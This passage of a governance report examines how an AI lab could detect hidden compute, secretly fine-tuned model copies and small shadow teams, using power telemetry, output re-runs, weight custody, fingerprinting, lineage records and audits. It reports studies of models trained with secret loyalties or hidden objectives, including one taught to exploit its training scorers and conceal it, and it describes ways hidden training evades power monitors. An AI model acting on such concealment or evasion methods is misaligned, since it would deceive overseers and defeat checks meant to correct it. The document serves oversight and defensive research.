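A reviewer who doubts the counters can test whether a supposedly idle chip is in use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending chips large calculations and timing the answers. The calculations are hard to pass to a smaller chip or a remote cloud, so a slow answer suggests that the chip was busy with something else. Reviewers can also physically inspect servers at random.

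A system for halting jobs in an emergency can supply another record. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. To do this for every job, a company needs a current list of jobs and a working connection to each. A reviewer can compare that list with the inventory. The company can also halt all the listed jobs in one cluster and check a minute later for chips that are still working, which must be running something the system does not control. Stopping 1,000 chips for ten minutes would cost the example lab about $330 in chip time and annoy the people whose jobs stopped. OpenAI presents its system as protection against dangerous models, and it would help against executives only if they could not secretly exempt a job from it.

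### Work hidden inside declared jobs

Matching servers to jobs fails if private work shares a server with a listed job, because that server is expected to be busy anyway. According to Baker and colleagues, useful work can occupy anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's capacity, so a busy chip may have plenty of room for other work.

Most research on this problem concerns treaties between governments. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how they produced those weights, and governments would monitor the chip supply so that no one could collect a large untracked stock. The design dealt with training, so it would not have revealed unlogged inference, and it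 left several technical problems unsolved.

By 2025 the proposals covered inference too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. That could work for a ban on large training runs, but it can't rule out an executive's private assistant, which could run on the few chip-hours that are always left over.

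Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check whether declared work accounts for the chips' time. An inspector can calculate how many chip-hours the work should have taken if it ran efficiently, estimate the number of operations from electricity use, or check whether the chips' power use over time fits the declared work. The efficiency calculation is the easiest for a company to adopt. If a team reports 200,000 chip-hours for a job that needed about 150,000 on similar machines, a reviewer can ask what happened to the other 50,000. Poorly written software is a common and innocent cause of such gaps, so the comparison will miss moderate padding.

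Treaty inspectors face a government that may control every engineer and log in the building. At a company, most engineers probably want the records to be right, so ordinary logs are more reliable evidence. But Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for months, and an executive's project could be a thousand times smaller, which would make it harder to detect.

#### How much a power meter can miss

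Electricity seems like an ideal independent record, but the energy that a chip uses per operation varies with the type of number and the data it is processing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work even a perfect meter would miss. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, the upper limit β is the smaller of two quantities:

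β = min(s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that declared work uses. The term s × h is the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work needs, and it grows with the amount of declared work. The term b is the uncertainty about the machine's idle power. On the other side, 1 − h is the capacity left over, and γ is how many times faster the hidden operations run than the declared ones.

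Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips give values of about 2.14 for s and 0.26 for b, with γ equal to 2. The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity. Both quantities then equal 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. This can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler format that the chip processes twice as fast. The figure is a cautious upper limit. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in hidden work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run.

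Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the limit to 34%, but only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which a power meter does not show. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power lower the limit to 5.9%, still nearly twelve times the 0.5% error assumed for the example lab. The lab could achieve a 0.5% error only by counting jobs and chip-hours, and its residual would then miss work hidden inside a declared job.

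#### Telling training from inference

Power records are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, explain that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because calculating weight updates takes twice as much computing as producing the output. This difference could help a reviewer find off-books fine-tuning on servers that should be doing only inference.

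Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, using the chips' built-in counters. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% with their current probe on families of models that their classifier had not seen. Both methods did worse when an operator mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference. Detection fell to 43% in the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari, and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp. A second test, which looks for each weight update separately, raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to at least 98%. Mixing updates into inference also slows training.

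These classifiers learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a method that records the current a chip draws during declared work and flags anything different. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 chip. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

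The results depended on honest recordings of the declared work. Kimpson used 340 five-second stretches of these recordings to set the alarm level. Adding 18 stretches of training to them made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign of a fault. A lab using this method should therefore have someone outside the team watch while it makes the recordings. It should also test the alarm periodically by running known training. The test has to resemble the hidden work closely, because Kimpson's faulty monitor still caught over 99% of ordinary, undisguised training.

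A meter for a whole building might also detect training, because training makes thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

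Kimpson's tests on real hardware used a small model on a single chip, and the building-wide results are simulated. No one has shown that these methods work on a large fleet serving many models to thousands of people. Even if they did, they would not distinguish an executive's private conversation with a listed model from anyone else's, because both are ordinary inference with similar power use.

### Re-running a sample of outputs

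Reviewers can also check whether the model that answered a request is the one in the inventory. They can give a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and compare the answers, but the same model can give different answers on different machines because of small rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

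A model's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. In this method, the lab records the seed with each answer. The reviewer then feeds the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks, token by token, whether the copy would have made the same choice with that seed. Over 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a compressed version whose weights were stored less precisely. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different types of chip.

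A side fine-tune running under the original model's name should fail the same test wherever its answers differ from that model's. If it behaves differently only when a certain person or topic comes up, most samples will miss it. The check takes fairly little computing, because a model can often process existing text three to five times faster than it can write new text. Rechecking 1% of all outputs would therefore take at most about a third of a percent of the original computing.

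Re-running works only on outputs that someone recorded. To cover unrecorded outputs, Cankaya and colleagues propose network taps, which are devices on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The taps would compute fingerprints of all the data passing through and send only those fingerprints to an auditor. The auditor could later pick some at random and require the operator to produce the original data and show which declared job it came from. An executive's office is normally outside the data centre, so the answers to an executive's private requests would cross a tap even if all logging inside the data centre were turned off.

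If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one if 0.1% of the records are false, however many records there are. If private work on a single server at the example lab produced 0.008% of the records, the auditor would need about 40,000 checks for the same chance of finding it. Only software could do that many checks in a month.

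Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design also requires that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, and that the operator stores all the original data, which raises the privacy problem again. For enforcing a company rule, comparing token totals from the gateway with those from the serving software would provide some of the same protection at much lower cost.

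### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar subtraction for decades. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, the operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what arrived and subtracts what left. The difference between that figure and the stock measured at the end is called "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

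The result is rarely zero, because nobody can measure every tank exactly or recover all the powder stuck in pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, therefore compares the result with the expected measurement error. At large plants, as at the example lab, that error can hide a significant removal. A hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a 1% error would have an error of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount at which the agency can't rule out a bomb. Inspectors also rely on seals and cameras, which can reveal a removal too small to show in the totals. Server-by-server records can similarly reveal computing use that the totals miss.

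A large discrepancy may still have an innocent explanation. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Most of it turned out to be powder stuck in the equipment. Kimpson makes the same point about his monitor. He compares its alarms to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which is a reason to investigate but not yet proof of a violation.

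Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material without finding a significant discrepancy. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, which the accounts for the declared material could not have revealed. Some of the work had taken place in uninspected buildings at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors already visited, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

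In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with undeclared nuclear activity. Countries that adopt it have to report more about their nuclear work and let inspectors visit more places, where they can take environmental samples. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA now treats whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete as separate questions. Their plan for AI likewise has one task to account for the use of known data centres and another to find unknown ones.

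### Computing outside the fleet

The equivalent of an undeclared site, for the example lab, would be a model running on someone else's machines. The lab's residual could then be zero. Rented computing does leave a bill, and cloud providers keep their own records of which customer had which chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using these records to calculate how much computing each customer used:

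computing used = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

When the provider can't measure computation directly, it can estimate the total from the chip-hours on the bill and a standard assumption about utilisation. A disclosure rule can avoid the uncertainty about utilisation by comparing the chip-hours on the bill with those in the inventory.

A customer could also split the work among several providers, so that each sees only a small part. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need to share information to counter this. The lab can detect such splitting more easily than any single provider, because all the bills in its own name should reach one finance department, which can add them up. The total should include expense claims and corporate card charges. But if the executive's own company pays, the bill never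 reaches the lab, and the reviewer has to rely on declarations of outside interests, the provider's records, and any sign that a copy of the weights left the lab.

Partners that host the lab's models have their own gateways and serving software. The hosting contract should require token totals from both, with the partner's own use counted separately, so that the lab's reviewers can make the same comparison they make for the lab's own systems.

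An executive could also use a rival developer's model. This would leave no trace in the lab's computing records, except perhaps a network connection and a payment, and a rule about the lab's own models would not cover it. But an ordinary customer gets only the rival's public version, and the rival has reasons to look for misuse. Using a rival's model is therefore less worrying than private access to an unreleased one, though it would still be useful for a project that does not need the best model available.

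Outsiders who try to do the subtraction can easily get it wrong. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An outsider who overestimates declared training will underestimate the residual. If an analyst estimated that the example lab's training run took 10 million chip-hours when it took 6 million, the extra 4 million could conceal about 5,500 chips running all month. Reviewers therefore need the lab's own job records and the right to check them against the machines.

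## Keeping track of model weights and fine-tuned copies

Computing records can show that a server did as much work as its inventory entry describes, but they rarely show whether it ran the listed model or a privately fine-tuned copy. To find such a copy, a reviewer needs records of the weights, including where each copy is, who can use it and which model each altered version came from.

### Why a side fine-tune is easy to miss

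AI developers routinely fine-tune models, and Forethought points out that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that breaks the developer's rules for it. If researchers at the example lab start 600 runs a week, one more won't attract attention.

A small run also uses very little computing. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token of training text. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, fine-tuning it on 60 million tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^19 operations. A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier, would need 25 hours, so an eight-chip server would finish in about three. The lab could not detect such a short job from its unexplained residual, but a server-by-server comparison might expose it.

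The altered model may then behave normally for almost everyone. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models fine-tuned to favour one politician in a narrow set of conversations. In everyday conversations, these models' output was statistically almost identical to that of the original models, so a colleague using one for ordinary work would have had little chance of noticing the change.

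### How small an adapter can be

Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that changes the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights untouched. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids called matrices. For a matrix W, the adapter consists of two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

altered matrix = W + B × A

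If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67.1 million numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W.

The rank limits how complicated the change to each matrix can be, but a simple change can still have a large effect. Lamerton and Roger's models used adapters of rank 16. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used rank 64 to train copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty.

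Suppose the example lab's largest model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, or 2 terabytes in total. Adapters for all its matrices, at the same 0.39%, would take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is true of a whole model, but an adapter is too small for the assumption to hold.

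Limits on outgoing data have the same weakness. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold its weights. If the example lab allowed 100 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 20 days to remove the full model, which would give the security team time to notice. Removing an adapter would take only about two hours. The lab could not set the limit low enough to catch adapters without also stopping ordinary transfers of data and logs.

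But an adapter does nothing until someone combines it with the original weights, either by having the serving software add it while the model runs or by merging the two into a new full-size file. In both cases a server has to load the result, so the lab should put its strictest check at the point where servers load weights and use its other controls to make that check reliable.

### Few stored copies and a logged way to use them

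The first control is custody, which means that every stored copy of the weights has a listed location and a named person responsible for it. Custody works better for weights than for most secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind AI systems, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. People can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

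The example lab could keep only four stored copies of a model, even though it might have the model in the memory of 4,000 servers. There could be one copy in each of two data centres, a backup, and one with a partner that hosts the lab's models. Servers would fetch the weights from these copies and delete their own copies when a job ended. A weekly scan of the lab's storage could then reveal a fifth copy, though not one on a private drive. The custody list would also show a copy that an executive had openly approved for another company, which a search for theft would miss.

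Researchers lose some convenience, since many would like a copy close to their own machines. In *Security*, a talk on data-centre and weight security, Lisa Thiergart said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move to storing weights only in data centres. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That statement doesn't give the number of copies each company had.

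The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the "low tens", while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Limiting access to a small group reduces the risk of theft, but an executive who chose all its members would have a shadow team that already has access. A disclosure rule can allow a small group to handle the weights if a much larger group can see the list of copies and the record of who used them.

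The second control lets people use the weights without having a copy of them. RAND notes that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, and it recommends interfaces that resist copying. A researcher would send a service some prompts, or a dataset and training settings. The service would run the job inside the data centre, log the request and return only the results. It would also automatically add each new fine-tuned variant to the lab's register, so researchers would not have to remember to list it.

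OpenAI has sold fine-tuning to outside customers on similar terms, letting them use the resulting model without receiving its weights. The company's own researchers are harder to serve this way, because they often need to change the training code or examine the model's internal activity, and a fixed set of requests would slow them down. The example lab could let its researchers run their own code inside the service, which would save the code in the log. Reviewers would find unusual code harder to interpret than a standard request, but they would still know who ran it, on which model and when.

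Forethought suggests the same kind of logged access for models without refusals. It also suggests that developers could make such a model only when a particular evaluation needs one, and perhaps delete it afterwards. A reviewer could then check when the model was created and when it was deleted. For example, a model made for a two-week test in March should not still be answering requests in June.

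### A second person's approval

Requiring two people to approve an action creates a witness and a record, though it does not detect anything by itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that several people approve a new model before it goes into production. The log would state who approved the model, what testing took place and how the model should behave. Someone independent would also check that the model running is the one the approvers saw.

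At least two developers have reported requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described this requirement for storage that held sensitive weights, and Anthropic's 2025 announcement listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its controls. Neither company described requiring approval for each fine-tuned variant, which would be a much larger burden.

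If a second person spent five minutes reviewing each of the example lab's 600 weekly runs, the reviews would take 50 hours a week, and the reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them. The lab would do better to require a second approval only when a variant leaves the researcher's own experiment, loses some of its refusals or gets a new stored copy. If that happened twenty times a week, the reviews would take less than two hours, and the reviewers could spend longer on each.

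Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives may influence the internal review, so two approvals from people whose careers depend on the same executive are not much better than one. At least one approver should be someone the executive cannot dismiss, as with changes to the scheduler. Forethought proposes that several people review all code used in developing a model, but acknowledges that two of them could conspire.

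Forethought also suggests dividing the work. One team could write the rules for a model's behaviour, another could turn the rules into training data, and a third could run the training. An executive who wanted a private variant would then need help from several teams or would have to bypass the usual process, and either would leave more witnesses. Dividing the work would also mean more meetings and slower experiments.

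### Fingerprints of everything a server loads

The kind of fingerprint that protects the inventory's log can also show whether anyone has changed a model since its approval. Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and regularly checking that the model still matches it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to repeat the check on models in use, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, because altered software on a server could report the expected fingerprint while running a different model.

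The check has to cover more than the main weights file. If the serving software adds an adapter while the model runs, that file doesn't change and its fingerprint still matches, so a lab that fingerprinted only that file would miss every fine-tune kept as a separate adapter. The server should compute separate fingerprints for the original weights, any adapter and the system prompt. The system prompt needs one because changing it alone can change a model's behaviour, as happened with Grok.

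Fingerprinting adds almost no work for researchers. One processor core can fingerprint roughly 2 gigabytes a second, so sixteen cores would need about a minute for the lab's 2-terabyte model. Harmless changes to the model create more work. Engineers often convert a model to a less precise number format to make it run faster, and the converted file has a completely different fingerprint even though the model behaves almost identically. The lab would have to register each conversion as a new version of its parent.

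Some developers already sign the models they publish, which lets a recipient confirm the fingerprint and the publisher. Nvidia does this for models in its public catalogue. A developer could use the same software internally without announcing it, so the public record is a poor guide to how common internal signing is.

A fingerprint can show that a file has changed, but not what the change does. It also can't reveal anything that happened before the first fingerprint was taken. If someone trained a secret loyalty into a model and then registered it, every later check would match. Banerjee and Aarne also note that fingerprints are much less useful during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no stable version to compare them with.

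### A lineage record for each variant

A lineage record fills part of that gap by connecting each variant to its parent model, its training data, the code and settings used, and the person who ran the training. It should also list any model that generated the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording this for every machine-written example. Without this information, a smaller model trained on the lab's outputs would seem unrelated to the lab's model, because it contains none of the original weights.

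Suppose the example lab combines its lineage record with a log of what its servers have loaded:

| Variant | Parent | Training data | Author | Servers using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Coding model 12 | Chip-design tests | Chip-design team | 25 |
| 102 | Variant 101 | Corrected chip-design tests | Chip-design team | 25 |
| 103 | Coding model 12 | Not recorded | Chief executive's office | 1 |
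| No entry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 |

The first two rows are complete. For variant 103, a reviewer should ask for the training data. The last row comes only from the servers' log, and its fingerprint matches no registered variant. The mismatch could be an engineer's mistake or an off-books deployment, and the reviewer can start by asking who had access to that server.

Reviewers can also compare the lineage record with the scheduler's list of jobs. If the scheduler started 600 fine-tuning jobs in a week and the record shows 570 new variants and 22 failed runs, eight jobs have no recorded result. This comparison would reveal an unrecorded fine-tune made on the lab's own machines, even if nobody had used it yet. It would not reveal one made on rented servers, which is another reason to control what the lab's servers can load.

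How much the lab should save depends on the kind of training. Banerjee and Aarne describe a very thorough version that keeps a snapshot and other details at every step, which they acknowledge would probably create major storage problems. Saving the lab's 2-terabyte model at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. A fine-tuning run that changed only an 8-gigabyte adapter over 1,000 steps would need 8 terabytes.

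The lab could store even less data and re-run a sample of the fine-tuning jobs instead. Repeating the 25 chip-hour job described earlier would cost $50 at the assumed $2 per chip-hour. If a reviewer trained the same parent on the recorded data and got a model that behaved quite differently from the registered variant, the record would probably be wrong. The reviewer would have to compare the models' answers rather than their weights, because training usually varies slightly between runs and the weights might not match exactly even if the record were right.

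Researchers would resent filling in a long form for each experiment, but software can collect nearly all of this when a job starts. Many AI teams already use experiment-tracking software, mainly so they can repeat good results. Weights & Biases, which sells such software, has named OpenAI as a customer. These records help a reviewer only if people cannot skip the tracking or edit the records later, so the lineage record should go into the same append-only log as the inventory.

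Forethought says that more research is needed on how to defend robustly against fine-tuning. It suggests that developers might log all fine-tuning or automatically test each new model against the rules for its behaviour, but warns that a model could be fine-tuned to pass such tests. For a disclosure rule, logging is more dependable than testing because it does not require anyone to guess what a hidden behaviour might be.

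### Servers that run only registered versions

The last control makes the others hard to ignore. Before a server at the example lab started a model, its loading software would compute the fingerprints of the weights, adapter and instructions and look them up in the register. If any were missing, the server would block the launch and log the attempt. An executive's assistant could still bring in an adapter on a phone, but couldn't use it on the lab's servers without registering it or getting someone to change the loading software.

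A strict version of this would heavily burden people who study fine-tuning, who may create dozens of variants in an afternoon and need to run each for only a few minutes. The lab could set aside research servers that automatically register every new variant and delete it after seven days unless someone renews it. These servers would not connect to the tools that other staff use. As in the inventory, repeated renewals would stand out, and so would a variant that the same two people used every day.

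Encryption can extend the control to copies that leave the approved servers. The lab would encrypt its stored weights, and a separate service would release the key only to a machine whose signed hardware report showed that it was running the approved loading software. Someone who copied the encrypted 2-terabyte file to a private server would be unable to use it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the hardware protection this relies on, was the right next step for securing weights. In mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support it.

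Apple has used a related method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its phones and computers. Apple publishes fingerprints of the server software in an append-only log, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running listed software. Apple designed this to protect customers' privacy, and its servers don't have to accommodate thousands of researchers' experiments. But it shows that a large company can run AI services under such a restriction.

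RAND's security levels are a useful source of controls, but they serve a different purpose from a disclosure rule. RAND's study covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights and expressly excludes unauthorised changes to a model. The highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) offers a first draft of requirements for that level and notes that some of them approximate government capabilities that private companies may lack.

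A company can detect an executive's side fine-tune without reaching SL5. Executives seldom have a spy agency's technical skill, but they can order an administrator to disable a check. The company should therefore worry less about sophisticated attacks and more about who can edit the register, change the loading software or release a key. It should require outside approval for each of those actions and keep a record that staff can see, as it should for changes to the scheduler's rules. If the key holder gives in to pressure, staff will at least have a dated record of the key's release.

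### What examining a model can add

A registered model could have a secret loyalty even if all these controls worked correctly. Its entry might describe a coding assistant and list the right parent and author, but someone has to examine the model to find out whether the description is true. Forethought recommends alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives, and wants auditors to have access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its edit history.

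*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) illustrates why this access matters. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all of them discovered the objective, using behavioural tests, searches of the data and tools that examine a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and read its answers, and it failed. Forethought's account of the experiment counts four successful teams instead of three, but its conclusion about access still holds.

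Sheshadri and colleagues tested audits on a larger scale, with 56 altered models that had learned not to admit their hidden behaviours. With each set of tools, an AI investigator made 16 attempts to uncover each model's hidden behaviour, and ended each attempt with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

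Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, made little difference on another, and sometimes made the investigator less successful. The investigator often failed to use a helpful tool or could not pick out the useful part of its output.

These success rates are probably higher than an auditor would achieve in practice, because the investigator was told that each model had a planted behaviour, and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. An auditor at the example lab would start with hundreds of variants, nearly all of them harmless, and would have to investigate the false alarms too. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

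Auditors did worse in Lamerton and Roger's study, which tested five ways of questioning their models and varied what the auditors knew in advance. When the auditors did not know whom a model favoured, none of the methods found anything, even if the auditors knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When they knew the beneficiary, the success rate ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the method and model. At 17%, about five answers in thirty were revealing, so an auditor who kept asking about the right person would probably have noticed something. When training had mixed the harmful examples into a much larger amount of ordinary data, even the best method produced at most one revealing answer in thirty.

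Auditors concerned about a company's own leadership have an advantage because they can make a short list of likely beneficiaries. Suppose the example lab has fifteen executives and major owners, and the auditors think of forty circumstances in which a loyalty might appear. Twenty conversations for each combination would make 12,000, which software could feasibly run. The auditors should put the same questions to the unaltered parent model, because some of Lamerton and Roger's unaltered models also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts. They can identify the parent from the lineage record.

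The training data may be easier to check than the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were from each of several datasets. In a dataset where one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. In a dataset where one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, and about twelve of the 100 conversations from the first dataset should have been harmful, so the highest rating probably missed more than half of them. But an investigator needs only one clear example to start asking questions. Lamerton and Roger caution that more sophisticated data might escape this check.

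Research on models' internal activity may eventually make audits more dependable. Banerjee and Aarne write that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors (harmful behaviours set off by a particular trigger) that questioning the model misses. But they consider model auditing significantly underdeveloped and warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to evade it. A lab that replaced its custody and lineage records with an audit would therefore be relying on weaker evidence.

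Auditors also examine only the models they are given. If the example lab hands over 570 registered variants and an executive's assistant is using another, even a perfect audit of the 570 will miss it. The auditors should therefore choose their sample from the loading logs of all servers, including research servers, and collect the weights directly from the machines. They should also compare each fingerprint with the register before they start, because a model running without an entry needs an explanation whether or not it has a hidden objective.

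## Detecting small trusted teams

An unregistered model or unexplained server activity eventually leads to a person, because someone loaded the weights and someone approved the cost. A member who talks or a colleague who notices can also expose a project that doesn't appear in machine records. How likely this is depends on how many people the project needs and who else handles its paperwork.

### The roles a hidden project needs

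At the example lab, a private project could need help from five kinds of staff, though one person may fill several roles.

| Role | What the project needs from it | Record that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights access | A copy of a model, or permission to run one | Custody list and loading log |
| Cluster administration | Servers, or an exemption from logging | Scheduler exceptions and busy servers |
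| Research | A fine-tuned variant or tools built around a model | Lineage record and time away from other work |
| Finance | Payment for rented chips, data or contractors | Invoices, budget codes and card charges |
| Legal | A licence to an outside company, or secrecy agreements | Contract files |

An executive who wants private advice from a listed model may need only one administrator to exempt an account from logging. Fine-tuning a model off the books also requires someone who can train models. Running a project through an outside company adds a lawyer, someone in finance and whoever transfers the weights. A rough guess is two people for the first case, four for the second and eight for the third.

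Training a secret loyalty into a widely used model would probably take two teams. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought the people best placed to do it were those who give a model its final personality and goals, because they could add a training stage without reporting it. Ideally they would also have help from the team that tests models for hidden aims. But if they could read the testers' code, they could train the model to pass the tests without the testers' help. Davidson gave this as a reason to keep the teams' work separate.

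A lab can influence how many loyal people an executive needs for a shadow project, even though it can't control how loyal they are. If one engineer can copy weights, assign servers and exempt accounts from logging, the executive has to win over only that engineer, but if those permissions are split among three people in different departments, the executive needs all three. A reviewer should therefore start by listing everyone who holds two or more of these permissions.

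Many people who help a hidden project will not know they are doing so. A clerk who pays an invoice for rented servers, for example, has no secret to leak. She can be a useful witness only if she can look up the project number on the invoice and find that no such project exists.

### Grimes's model of leaks

The best-known formula for how long a group can keep a secret comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that very large supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. For a group of constant size, the formula is:

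L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the probability that each person exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. φ is the probability that at least one of them does so in a year, which the formula treats as a yearly rate of leaks. L is the probability that at least one leak has exposed the secret after t years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed:

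- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counted 30,000 people, the agency's entire staff.
- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. He counted 6,700 people.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory relied on unsound methods for at least six years after its managers had learned of the problem. He counted 500 people.

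He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave leak rates of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 per million people per year. He used the lowest, which amounts to one leak for every 244,000 years that someone spends knowing a secret.

For a team of 20 people, about the size of DeepMind's trading team, over two years:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^20 ≈ 0.0000818

L = 1 − e^(−2 × 0.0000818) ≈ 0.000164

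The chance of a leak is therefore about 0.016%, or one in 6,100. Taken literally, this figure would mean that a disclosure rule would produce almost no reports from members of a shadow team.

But the same rate gives implausibly low results for larger groups. If all 3,000 employees of the example lab shared a secret for five years, the chance of a leak would be only 6%. With the rate from the FBI case, it would be 93%. For the team of 20, the FBI rate gives about a 1% chance of a leak over two years, sixty times the first estimate.

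Grimes chose his numbers to favour the conspirators. He acknowledges that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM. If 300 did, the leak rate from that case would be a hundred times higher, and the team of 20 would have a 1.6% chance of exposure. But all three secrets he used came out, which biases the estimate upward. If ten agencies had each kept a secret like PRISM and only one had leaked within six years, the true rate would be about a seventh of the estimate based on the leak alone. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it. Checking this would require a list of secrets that nobody exposed.

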